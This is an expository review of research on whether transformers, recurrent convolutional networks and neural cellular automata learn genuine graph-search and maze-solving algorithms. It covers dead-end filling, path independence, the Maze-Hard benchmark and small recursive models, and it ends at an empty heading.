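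Part of the difficulty was how far back the network had to look in the steps it had written. After ordinary training, a seven-layer network was perfect when it did not need to backtrack, but only 56% accurate when it had to go back two places and 15% accurate when it had to go back fifteen. Inserting blank tokens at random points among the written steps raised accuracy at fifteen places to 87%, but did not help with larger graphs.

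A second format split each step in two, with the network first choosing a visited node that still had an unexplored neighbour, then naming that neighbour. On large graphs it did well at choosing the node but badly at naming the neighbour, although naming requires only finding an edge in the input and checking that the node at its other end has not been visited.

Written steps had worked better in Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad and in the breadth-first search with an explicit pointer, so the benefit seems to depend on how much of the bookkeeping the written format handles. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) trained small transformers on written walks over star graphs that took a useful step 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. The networks looped when the useful step was hard to learn, which is another way written steps can go wrong.

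### Later attempts to overcome the difficulty

Later work explains part of the difficulty and avoids it in simplified models, but search still becomes harder for ordinary transformers to learn as graphs grow.

Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studied star graphs, on which Bachmann and Nagarajan had found that ordinary language-model training fails. The network must write out the arm that ends at a given node. An eight-layer transformer could not learn this even for two arms and nine nodes in total. It failed because the training input for each prediction already includes the correct previous node, so the network can find every node but the first by looking up one edge. Choosing the first node requires tracing the whole arm, and the network has to learn this from a single prediction per example.

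Hiding or replacing some of the correct nodes during training made the task learnable. The network then sometimes had to bridge two or three edges, so it could learn from easier versions of the full problem. Easy cases also made the cycle task learnable. But the gains shrank as the number and length of the arms grew, and Frydenlund reports the same problem with scale as Saparov and colleagues.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write a correct depth-first search. One attention head gives a high score to the nodes that the current node has edges to, and cancels those already written. Another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. In the earlier example, suppose the transformer has written 8, 4, 1. Node 1 has no edges out, so the second head sends the search back to 4. There the first head cancels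 node 1, so the search goes back to 8, where the first head cancels node 4 and selects node 3.

Ma and Sojoudi trained a network on renumbered copies of a single 16-node graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with eight dead ends. The trained network chose a valid next step in all 64,325 test positions, taken from 300 random directed graphs, many of them with cycles. The skill transferred to new shapes, but the researchers had fixed the first layer and part of the second by hand and chosen the starting weights carefully. The network handles only graphs with the number of nodes it was built for. Ma and Sojoudi show that its width must grow with that number, because the network has to distinguish every possible set of visited nodes.

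In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a form of size generalisation: a network trained on trees one and two levels deep can also search deeper ones. The network explores a hidden tree one move at a time, observes only the node it has reached, and earns a reward only when it finds the goal. One attention head tracks which branches it has already tried at the current node, and another triggers a return to the parent after a failure. This setting avoids much of the difficulty of general graphs, because the network never has to find an edge in a long list, and in a tree it can never reach the same node by two routes. The two heads also have a simplified form that suits this task.

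### Learning one graph by heart

In all of these experiments except the last, the graph is part of the input. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, by Amit Roy and Abulhair Saparov, trains each network on one fixed graph that never appears in the input. The network receives two node numbers and answers whether the first can reach the second. It trains on most pairs and is tested on the rest, so it has to store the graph in its weights.

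On a grid whose edges all point right or up, one node can reach another if neither coordinate decreases. For example, (1, 3) can reach (4, 5) but not (4, 2). A network that learns these coordinates can answer by comparing them, without following a path. The four-layer transformers were nearly perfect on two-dimensional grids, where larger networks did better than smaller ones. The transformers did much worse on five-dimensional grids with 100 nodes, and adding nodes to the grid improved performance more than enlarging the network did.

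Accuracy on separate chains was higher when the chains were longer. With ten chains, it was about 60% for 50 nodes in total, 80% for 100, and nearly 100% for 200 or more. With 100 nodes, one or five chains were easy and ten or more were hard. Two coordinates are enough to arrange any number of chains, so the lack of a simple low-dimensional arrangement, which Roy and Saparov blame, holds only for a single coordinate. For example, the chains A→B→C and D→E→F can be arranged with A, B and C at (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13), and D, E and F at (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but from one chain to the other, one rises and the other falls.

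The amount of data is a better explanation, and Roy and Saparov also mention it. Ten chains of five nodes contain only 60 connected pairs more than one step apart, compared with 1,710 in ten chains of twenty nodes, and the test set takes a large share of those 60.

Whether the coordinate rule is an algorithm or a shortcut depends on the task. For questions about one fixed graph, the rule is exact at any distance if the coordinates are right. It does not solve connectivity in general, because each new graph needs new coordinates, which the network can get only through further training. The network has therefore learned something closer to a compressed table of answers. For example, if an edge is added from C to D, breadth-first search on the new list of edges finds all nine new connections between the two chains, while the stored coordinates give the wrong answer for all nine.

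Training can build such a table from surprisingly little information. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained transformers to memorise the edges of star graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. For three-quarters of the arms, the networks also learned which node next to the centre leads to a given end node. They could then name the correct node for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, over distances of up to ten steps. The same kind of network fails even on very small star graphs when the graph is given in the prompt instead.

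Training placed the numerical representations of an arm's two ends close together, so the network could find the right first node by proximity. This happened even when it trained only on single edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect this arrangement to the patterns that remain after multiplying the table of edges by itself many times, so training does part of the matrix powering in advance. The representations are approximate, however, and a correct answer on a memorised graph of 50,000 nodes is not evidence that the network can search a new graph of ten nodes.

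### Circuits for rings

Researchers know much less about how transformers find cycles. In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) looked for the parts of a transformer that identify which nodes lie on a ring. The transformer reads a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. The workshop paper has two published abstracts that differ on the result. One reports circuits for detecting ring nodes, with the answer readable from the early layers. The other, on the conference's website, concludes that the network accumulates evidence that nodes are not on a ring "rather than building a cycle detection circuit". Both describe the shortest-path task as a series of steps through several layers, and the first abstract compares one of these steps to breadth-first search.

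If the network does rule nodes out, it probably uses their degree, since a node with one edge cannot lie on a ring and the network computes degrees in its early layers. Removing each such node and repeating the rule would amount to dead-end filling, which finds every ring node in a graph with a single ring. It fails when another node connects two rings. Suppose a seventh node joins the two triangles of the running example, with one edge to node 3 and one to node 4. This graph has no dead ends, so the rule would keep node 7, which lies on no ring. Depth-first search would classify node 7 correctly, so such graphs could distinguish the two methods.

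## Do networks trained on small mazes learn a method that works on all mazes?

Unlike the transformers in the previous section, networks that take in a maze as a picture can accept mazes larger than those in their training data. A convolutional network computes each pixel's new values from the 3-by-3 block of pixels around it and uses the same weights everywhere, so it runs on a picture of any size. If it also repeats a single block of layers, the experimenter can apply the block more times on a larger maze. Such recurrent networks have solved mazes hundreds of times larger than those they trained on. This is some of the strongest evidence that a network can learn an algorithm for these tasks, but tests on mazes of a different shape suggest that the algorithm is not the intended one.

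### Small mazes in training, larger ones in the test

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares. In the input picture, walls are black, open squares are white, and two coloured squares mark the start and the goal. The network outputs whether each pixel lies on the path, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

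These sizes count walls as well as cells. Every second square in a row or column is a cell, and the square between two neighbouring cells is either open or a wall, so a 9×9 maze has only 25 cells. A 13×13 maze has 49 cells, a 59×59 maze 900, a 99×99 maze 2,500 and a 201×201 maze 10,201. A depth-first generator like the one described earlier made the mazes, so none of them has loops. About 558 million loop-free mazes are possible with 25 cells, even before choosing a start and goal, so memorising 50,000 of them would not help much with new ones.

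The recurrent network has one layer that reads the picture, a block of four layers that it repeats, and three layers that produce the answer. With 20 repetitions, or steps, it has 84 layers. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% when Schwarzschild and colleagues ran them for five extra steps.

Recurrent networks, which repeat one block of layers, outperform feed-forward networks, which have separate weights in every layer, mainly on mazes larger than those in training. At a depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the 13×13 mazes, compared with 22.5% for feed-forward networks. Feed-forward networks also cannot run for longer, because they have no block to repeat. On new 9×9 mazes, both kinds scored above 97%. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) likewise found that recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal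 depth score almost the same on mazes of the size they were trained on.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also plotted the recurrent network's output after each step. In one example, the output showed two routes leaving the red square by the fourth step, and only the correct path by the seventh. But at the ninth step a few pixels flipped, making the answer wrong again.

### Running longer without getting worse

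This deterioration becomes severe when the networks run for many more steps than in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call it "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it.

The first is to feed the original picture into every step, along with the network's current state. Earlier networks received the picture only once, so they could lose details of the maze as small errors built up in the state.

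The other change, progressive training, varies the state from which training starts. The network first runs for a random number of steps without updating its weights. It then continues from the resulting state for another random number of steps, up to a combined total of 30, and its weights are updated using the error at the end. A network trained this way cannot rely on behaviour that works only at, say, the fifth step, because it may start from any state. Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad has a similar effect on a transformer, since it removes information about how many steps the transformer has already written.

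Bansal and colleagues trained all their networks on 9×9 mazes. The table shows the average percentage of larger mazes that each kind of network solved at its best number of steps.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent | 85.6 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, picture fed in at every step | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Recurrent, both changes | 99.9 | 97.3 |

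All five kinds of network solved at least 99.7% of new 9×9 mazes, so an in-distribution test would not have separated them. On larger mazes, feeding in the picture at every step makes the largest difference. Training does not always find the solution that works on large mazes, and without progressive training, accuracy on 59×59 mazes varied much more from one run to another. The averages exclude networks that did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data, which removed one in five of the maze networks that received the picture at every step.

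With 2,000 steps, the best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. An exact method would make no errors, but a crude rule of thumb would make many more than these. Bansal and colleagues also show one 801×801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 steps, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

Success on somewhat larger mazes does not guarantee success on much larger ones. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained networks with a loss that penalised long run times. The networks reached over 99% accuracy in training and 93.8% on 33×33 mazes, but solved no 59×59 mazes.

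### The same end state from any start

Changing a network's state partway through a run tests whether its answer depends on the picture or on the steps it has already taken. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on 13×13 mazes for 50 steps, then replaced each network's state with the state from a different maze. Networks that received the picture at every step still solved the current maze. The version with both changes solved every maze after the swap, in about 29 steps on average, compared with 22 from an ordinary start. It also recovered when they added random noise to its state or set the state to zero. Networks that received the picture only once solved no mazes after any of these disruptions.

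Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. A system is path independent if its long-run behaviour on a given input does not depend on its starting state. For example, if we repeatedly replace a number x with x + 1, the result depends on where we began and how long we continued. If we instead repeatedly replace x with (x + 1)/2, every starting number approaches 1, and extra repetitions can only bring it closer. Starting from 5 gives 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, while starting from −3 gives −1, 0, 0.5 and so on.

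A path-independent network must receive the maze at every step. Its final state does not depend on its starting state, so if the maze were given only in the starting state, the final state could not depend on the maze.

Anil and colleagues mostly studied equilibrium models. An equilibrium model searches for a state that a block leaves unchanged and reads the answer from that state, instead of running the block for a set number of steps. To measure path independence, they run the network on two inputs, then run it again on each input, starting from the other's final state. The score is 1 if each input's new final state points in the same direction as its old one.

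On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. When Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would make the networks fail, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none. Two path-independent networks, trained on 9×9 mazes with different methods, solved 99.9% and 100% of 25×25 mazes.

The score correlated closely with accuracy across many networks, but this alone does not prove that path independence causes the accuracy. To test causation, Anil and colleagues changed how networks were trained on a task simpler than mazes, which was to work out at each position in a string of bits whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Starting half of the examples from random states raised both the score and accuracy on harder problems, and penalising path independence lowered both. They did not run these interventions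 on mazes, so the case for mazes rests on the correlation and the swapped-state tests.

### Right answers from a state that never settles

Bansal and colleagues attribute the success of their networks to convergence, meaning that the state changes less and less until it stays near a solution. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this explanation in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024, published at AAAI in 2026). They used the best maze network from each of the two earlier papers, which they call DT-Net (Bansal and colleagues) and PI-Net (Anil and colleagues). Each has about 780,000 parameters and was trained on the same 9×9 mazes.

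Knutson and colleagues first confirmed the results on maze size, using 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 but less accurate on larger mazes, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 steps. PI-Net also depended heavily on a limit in the procedure that searches for its final state. With what appears to be the original limit, it failed on every 49×49 maze, so they raised the limit, which used more memory.

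They then recorded the networks' states from step 3,001 to step 3,400 and examined the shape of the resulting set of points. A network that has settled gives a single cluster, one that alternates between two states gives two clusters, and one that circles through a series of states traces a loop. Algebraic topology provides standard ways to count these clusters and loops.

On each maze, PI-Net settled into a single state. DT-Net did so on only 15 of the 100 mazes of size 9×9 and on none of the larger ones. It usually ended up alternating between two states, including on 98 of the 100 mazes of size 59×59. On a few mazes it switched back and forth between two loops.

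This behaviour had no visible effect on accuracy. DT-Net got every maze right while its state kept changing, and PI-Net's state settled on all the 69×69 mazes but it solved some of them wrongly. A changing state can give a constant answer because the final layers turn many different states into the same picture. For example, if a pixel counts as part of the path whenever a certain number is positive, its label stays the same while that number alternates between 3 and 5.

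Convergence to a fixed state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that one of their maze networks fell into different repeating patterns under two solving procedures and was at least 99.9% accurate with both. This is why their definition of path independence requires the same long-run behaviour from every start, rather than a single final state. A program that reads the answer only after the state stops changing would never get one from DT-Net.

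### Changing the shape of the maze

In the tests of maze size, as in training, the start was always in a dead end and the mazes had no loops. Knutson and colleagues varied each of these features separately.

Both networks solved every 9×9 maze whose start was a dead end. With the start in a random cell, DT-Net solved 72% of mazes that size and PI-Net solved 94%. Some random starts are still dead ends, so both networks must fail more often than this on starts with several exits. Accuracy fell further with each additional exit. The share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes, and running the networks for longer did not help.

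A start with three exits does not make the task harder, because breadth-first search checks three neighbours in its first round instead of one. The mistakes were often in the start cell or right next to it, possibly because the only opening beside the start in training was always on the path. A network could therefore mark that opening without checking where it led. However, Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which mazes the networks solved, and some wrong answers omitted large parts of the path.

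Loops reduced accuracy far more. To create them, Knutson and colleagues raised the percolation, the chance of opening each remaining wall in a loop-free maze. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as percolation rose above zero, and PI-Net's results were nearly identical. Running DT-Net for more than 30 steps made no difference to its answers, so this failure differs from running out of steps on a large maze, which extra steps can fix.

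### Dead-end filling by hand

Knutson and colleagues noticed that DT-Net's wrong answers contained the loops from the input, and recognised this as the typical failure of dead-end filling. Dead-end filling repeatedly closes every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no such cells remain.

Suppose a three-by-three maze has cells numbered from left to right and top to bottom, with open connections 1–2, 2–3, 2–5, 5–8, 8–7, 7–4, 8–9 and 9–6. The maze has no loops, since its eight connections join all nine cells. The start is cell 1 and the goal is cell 9. A second maze is identical except that the wall between 4 and 5 is also open, which creates the loop 4–5–8–7.

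| Round | Loop-free maze | Maze with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | closes 3, 4 and 6 | closes 3 and 6 |
| 2 | closes 7 | nothing to close |
| Cells left open | 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 |

In the loop-free maze, the remaining cells are exactly the path from start to goal. In the other maze, cells 4 and 7 stay open because each has two open neighbours, so the remaining cells include the whole loop. The shortest path is still 1, 2, 5, 8, 9. Breadth-first search from cell 1 finds it in both mazes, because the search reaches the goal through cell 8 in four steps, before it could get there by the longer route through 4 and 7.

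A loop far from the path causes the same error. Every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the rule never closes any of them, and the corridor joining the loop to the rest of the maze also stays open. Dead-end filling therefore gives a wrong answer on every connected maze that contains a loop.

We can predict from this how a perfect dead-end filler would score. A 9×9 maze has 40 pairs of adjacent cells, and a loop-free maze has openings between 24 of them, which leaves 16 walls. The method succeeds only if all 16 stay closed, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁶ at percolation p. This is 85% at p = 0.01, 19% at 0.1 and 3% at 0.2. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 such walls, so even at p = 0.01 it will almost certainly contain a loop. Extra steps cannot help, because the method has no dead ends left to fill.

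### How closely the network matches the method

Knutson and colleagues wrote a dead-end filling program and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where both were wrong.

Only mazes with loops can provide evidence that the network learned dead-end filling. A loop-free maze has one correct path, so a network that had learned breadth-first search would also agree with the dead-end-filling program. On a maze with loops the two methods differ, and if the network makes the same mistakes as the program, that is hard to explain unless the network does something very close to dead-end filling.

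Matching outputs do not prove that the network follows the same steps, and Knutson and colleagues say only that DT-Net has learned to "emulate" the method. They cite earlier work by Schwarzschild and others as some evidence that the intermediate steps match too. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a post on the AI safety forum Alignment Forum, also reports that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze pictures seems to solve loop-free mazes this way, discarding at each step the cells that have only one remaining neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. The method suits a convolutional network well because whether to discard a cell depends only on its immediate surroundings.

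DT-Net and dead-end filling differ in how they handle the start cell. If the start moves from cell 1 to cell 2 in the loop-free maze above, dead-end filling closes 1, 3, 4 and 6, then 7, and leaves the correct path 2, 5, 8, 9. Dead-end filling works equally well whether the start has one exit or several, whereas DT-Net fails on 28% of 9×9 mazes with a random start. The 98.8% agreement between them holds for mazes whose start is a dead end, as in training. DT-Net seems to have learned dead-end filling plus some extra rule about the start that was harmless in training.

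PI-Net is harder to classify. On mazes with loops, its output often looks like that of dead-end filling with some segments missing, so the two rarely match exactly.

### Why the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation

Knutson and colleagues suggest that these failures may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities on new inputs but applies them to the wrong objective. The intended objective is to mark the shortest path. The objective that fits DT-Net's behaviour is to mark every cell that remains after closing the dead ends. The training mazes had no loops, so both objectives gave the same answer on every training example, and training did not favour either one.

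On a maze with loops, DT-Net still fills the dead ends correctly and then stops, as one would expect of a method that correctly solves a different problem. Dead-end filling is exact on loop-free mazes of any size, so increasing the size alone could never reveal that the network had learned it instead of a general path-finding method. By contrast, the degree rule that Ye and colleagues found in transformers was only approximately right even on the training graphs.

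Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. Dead-end filling is a plausible candidate because it needs neither the record of distances nor the trace back from the goal that breadth-first search requires to mark a shortest path.

### Training on a few looped mazes

If the training data allowed the wrong method, adding mazes with loops should rule it out. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes with different percolation values. They also trained a simplified equilibrium model called IT-Net and, for comparison, a 30-layer feed-forward network. They tested each network on mazes of many sizes and percolation values, with 1,000 mazes per combination.

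Training with a percolation of only 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. By the calculation above, about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop at this setting. That may be enough to matter because dead-end filling would fail on all of them, limiting a network that used it to about 85% accuracy in training.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the jump may mean the network switches to a different kind of method, one that can handle loops, but they could not identify the method. DT-Net trained without loops solved large loop-free mazes perfectly. The networks trained with loops were more accurate overall, but they did worse as the mazes grew larger. Accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes in size or in loops, which is the usual pattern for a network that has not learned an algorithm.

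The two kinds of change are hard to separate in this test because the number of loops grows with the size of the maze. A 59×59 maze has 841 walls that could open and a 9×9 maze has 16, so at the same percolation the larger maze has about 50 times as many extra openings. A large looped maze therefore contains many overlapping loops, which a small training maze rarely does.

DT-Net and IT-Net have different designs but did about equally well overall, so the choice of network mattered less than the training data. However, among the networks trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net was the best at solving mazes with loops. In one example it found a shortest path different from the reference solution, and in another it found a valid path of length 11 where the shortest was 8. So networks trained on the same loop-free data can learn methods that fail in different ways on loops.

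Teaching networks the steps of a search has not produced a method that works on all mazes either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* trained recurrent convolutional networks to reproduce search strategies based on classical algorithms. The networks reproduced the strategies on test mazes, but did worse on every generalisation test than networks trained only on the final answer. Accuracy collapsed on mazes with a different topology, whichever strategy the networks were taught. Lotfi and colleagues' step-by-step sketches helped with longer paths, but their mazes had no loops in training or testing.

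### Newer designs and the mazes that test them

In 2026, several new designs transferred to larger mazes, some with far fewer parameters. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking results. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all apply the same small network. At each step, a cell reads its own state and its eight neighbours, then updates itself with a certain probability, so the cells do not all update at once. The design prevents information from passing through walls.

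Etcheverry and colleagues trained an automaton with about 10,000 parameters on the 9×9 mazes. The table compares it with Bansal and colleagues' 784,000-parameter network.

| Maze size | Automaton, accuracy | Automaton, steps | Bansal and colleagues' network, accuracy | Bansal and colleagues' network, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 | 100.0 | 300 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 59×59 | 100.0 | 2,000 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
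| 201×201 | 100.0 | 13,000 | 74.0 | 2,000 |

The automaton needs more steps because information moves by at most one square per step, but each step takes so little computation that it uses about one-fortieth as much in total on 201×201 mazes. The automaton's activity spreads from cell to cell along the corridors at once. Waves then travel back from the dead ends and switch off the corridors that lead nowhere, until only the path is left. Etcheverry and colleagues describe this as a seemingly exact algorithm.

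As with progressive training, the automaton often started training examples from states it had reached earlier. Etcheverry and colleagues also disturbed these states with noise and damage. Removing either technique weakened the transfer to harder problems. During testing, they erased the states of random patches of cells partway through a 201×201 maze, and the automaton rebuilt the missing parts and finished the path.

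Perfect accuracy on 10,201 cells after training on 25 is stronger evidence of a scalable method than any earlier result. But the mazes come from the generator Bansal and colleagues used, so they have no loops, and the start is always a dead end. A method that switches off corridors by working back from dead ends has nowhere to start in a loop, so it could fail in the same way as DT-Net, and testing on larger mazes of the same kind would not reveal this. Etcheverry and colleagues report good results on 30×30 mazes with several possible routes, but they used a separate, larger automaton trained on such mazes, so those results do not show how the small one would perform on them.

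*Metriplector* (Oprisa and Toth, 2026) takes a different approach, based on equations from physics. Its network assigns a strength to the connection between each pair of neighbouring cells and places sources in the maze, much as one might connect a battery to a grid of resistors. It then solves for the resulting field across the grid and reads the path from it. The maze version has about 44,000 parameters. Trained on 250 loop-free 15×15 mazes, it scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on 39×39 mazes, but only 0.43 without an adjustment for grid size. A damping term in the equation makes each source's influence fade exponentially with distance, which may be why the network needs the adjustment on larger grids.

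These are F1 scores, which combine the share of path cells that the network marks with the share of marked cells that are on the path. They are much more lenient than exact-match accuracy. If a path has 100 cells and the network misses two of them, the F1 score is 0.99, even though the marked route does not connect start to goal. A network could therefore score 0.95 to 0.99 while solving few or none of the mazes completely.

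Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, changed the style of the mazes and kept the size constant. In their automaton, each cell learns which grid positions to read, depending on the input, instead of always reading its neighbours. They trained it on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 and tested it on mazes from a generator based on Prim's algorithm, which builds a maze outward from a growing region. All its answers were valid paths, and 99.4% were the shortest possible. This is evidence against a shortcut tied to one generator's style of maze, which the size tests do not rule out. It does not show whether the method would work on a larger grid, and this is less certain than for a strictly local rule because the automaton's cells can read distant positions.

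## Do small recursive models that solve hard mazes use a search algorithm?

Most of the recurrent networks in the previous section trained on 9×9 mazes without loops, where any path from start to goal is also the shortest. Since 2025, several small transformers have solved larger mazes that have loops and often millions of equally short paths. They reuse one or two small blocks of layers many times, which gives them enough computation for a long search. Researchers have examined the inner workings of some of these models but have not identified a search algorithm. The benchmark they use also can't show whether the models' method would work on other kinds of maze.

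### The Maze-Hard benchmark

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Maze-Hard benchmark. Each maze is a 30×30 grid of open and blocked cells, and the network must mark a shortest path from start to goal. Wang and colleagues used an existing generator but kept only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. In a 30×30 grid without walls, no two cells are more than 58 steps apart, so these paths wind a good deal. The benchmark has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.

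Both sets have the same size and come from the same generator, so Maze-Hard is an in-distribution test. A high score shows that a network has done more than memorise its training mazes, but not that it can solve 40×40 mazes, other styles of maze, or even 30×30 mazes with short paths, which the filter removed.

The scores also depend on how one treats ties between equally short paths. Wang and colleagues count any valid shortest path as correct. But as Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, the usual scoring accepts only the one path stored with each maze. A maze whose shortest route passes 20 open spots, each with two equally short ways through, has at least 2²⁰ (about a million) shortest paths. The generator's search program chose the stored path using a fixed tie-breaking rule.

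This rule caused trouble when researchers added flipped and rotated copies of the training mazes. Suppose the rule gives moving right priority over moving down. In an open block of two by two cells, the path from the top left to the bottom right then goes through the top right cell. If we flip the maze about that diagonal, the stored path goes through the bottom left cell instead, which breaks the rule. The network then trains on contradictory examples. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) report that one model's score fell from 84.6% to 11.7% when such copies were in the training data, but reached 94.5% when the path for each copy was recomputed using the original rule.

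### How the models iterate

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules of four transformer layers each. Each module keeps a state, which holds a list of numbers for every maze cell. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its state twice, using the maze and the high-level state, and then the high-level module updates its state once, using the new low-level state. Two cycles make a segment. The model runs up to 16 segments, each continuing from the states the previous one left, for a total of up to 384 layers of computation with only 27 million parameters.

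Training corrects HRM after every segment. To save memory, it calculates the correction only through the last update of each module. The mathematical justification for this shortcut assumes that further updates would no longer change the modules' states. HRM matched the stored path on 74.5% of the test mazes, while a transformer of the same size without repetition solved none.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) questions that assumption in *Less is More*, because HRM makes only four updates before it applies the shortcut and has probably not settled by then. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network and two states, a current answer and a working state. The network updates the working state several times from the maze, the answer and the working state itself, and then updates the answer. Training backpropagates through one whole round of these updates, so TRM does not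 need the assumption. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 85.3%.

A version of TRM that replaced attention with fixed weights for each pair of positions scored zero on mazes, although it beat the attention version on Sudoku. A likely reason is that the rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku never change, whereas which cells of a maze affect one another depends on the walls.

Glass and colleagues simplified TRM further. Their model, STRM, has a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others average over many updates. Its best score was about equal to TRM's with the corrected training paths, but its training was more stable, whereas one of the two TRM runs fell from 94.0% to 72.1% by the end of training.

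Davis and colleagues built a search algorithm around the network in their Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT). The algorithm searches through partly completed answers instead of moving through the maze. Every cell begins as undecided between "on the path" and "off the path". The network, four layers applied 16 times, estimates how likely each option is, and the program rules out the unlikely ones. If undecided cells remain, the program picks one at random, gives it the option that the network rates higher, and runs the network again. When a separate output signals that the decisions so far leave no solution, the run starts again from the original maze.

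| Model | Parameters | Matches the stored path (%) | Any shortest path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 74.5 | 84.6 |
| TRM | 7 million | 85.3, or 94.5 with corrected training paths | 91.9 |
| STRM | 6.8 million | 94.2 | – |
| LDT | 1.8 million | – | 99.8 |

The last column comes from Davis and colleagues, who trained their own copies of HRM and TRM. Their copy of HRM found a shortest path in 84.6% of the mazes but matched the stored path in only 16.7%, probably because it had trained on flipped and rotated mazes. Like Glass and colleagues, they used test scores to choose the best training checkpoint, which slightly inflates every model's score.

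Davis and colleagues tested LDT on larger puzzles than those in training, but they used a kind of Sudoku made of joined hexagons instead of mazes. After training on puzzles of four to six hexagons, LDT solved 99.3% of those with seven but only 50.0% of those with ten, and gave wrong answers to another 30.9%. After training on six to eight hexagons, it solved 99.4% of those with nine or ten. Accuracy stayed high on slightly larger puzzles and then fell, as it did for Saparov and colleagues' transformers on longer searches.

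### What happens inside the models

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer at intermediate steps. In mazes, HRM seemed to mark several possible routes at once, remove the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine an outline of the solution. They call this interpretation preliminary because the intermediate answers do not show how the model produced them.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) measured the same process by counting how often HRM's marked cells formed a valid path from start to goal, not necessarily the shortest. They did so in 24.7% of cases after the first segment and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. Each segment has 24 layers, so most routes were complete within about 48 layers. A breadth-first search advancing one cell per layer from both ends would have covered only 96 steps by then, too few for these mazes. HRM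 must therefore carry information along the maze faster than that, which attention allows. It might join up stretches of path, like the path-merging transformers described earlier, but other fast methods could produce the same result. Dead-end filling cannot be the whole method, because it would leave every loop marked.

Rodrigues and Kang then replaced HRM's low-level state with one from a different maze, and the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last segment, when the share fell by 26 points. The route in progress therefore seems to be mainly in the low-level state, while the high-level state seems to matter most when the model outputs its answer. This does not fit the idea that the high-level module plans and the low-level module fills in details. In Sudoku, by contrast, the high-level state held the developing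 solution.

They also trained simple classifiers to read facts about the maze from the states. One classifier predicted whether the final path was valid with 95.7% accuracy, but about 93% of final paths are valid, so always answering "valid" would do nearly as well. Removing the directions the classifiers relied on harmed HRM no more than removing random ones. The model therefore doesn't necessarily use a fact that a classifier can read from its states.

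In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) studied how far information travels by adding noise to one cell's state and measuring which other cells changed. In TRM, 58% of the change from a high-level update stayed within one step along the maze path, compared with about 3% for a low-level update. Repeated cycles spread these local changes more widely. The short reach of high-level updates also contradicts the idea that the high level is a global planner. Slow spreading from cell to cell would resemble the front of a breadth-first search, but the experiment measures only how far a disturbance reaches, not what information it carries, such as distances or possible routes.

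### Reasoning or guessing?

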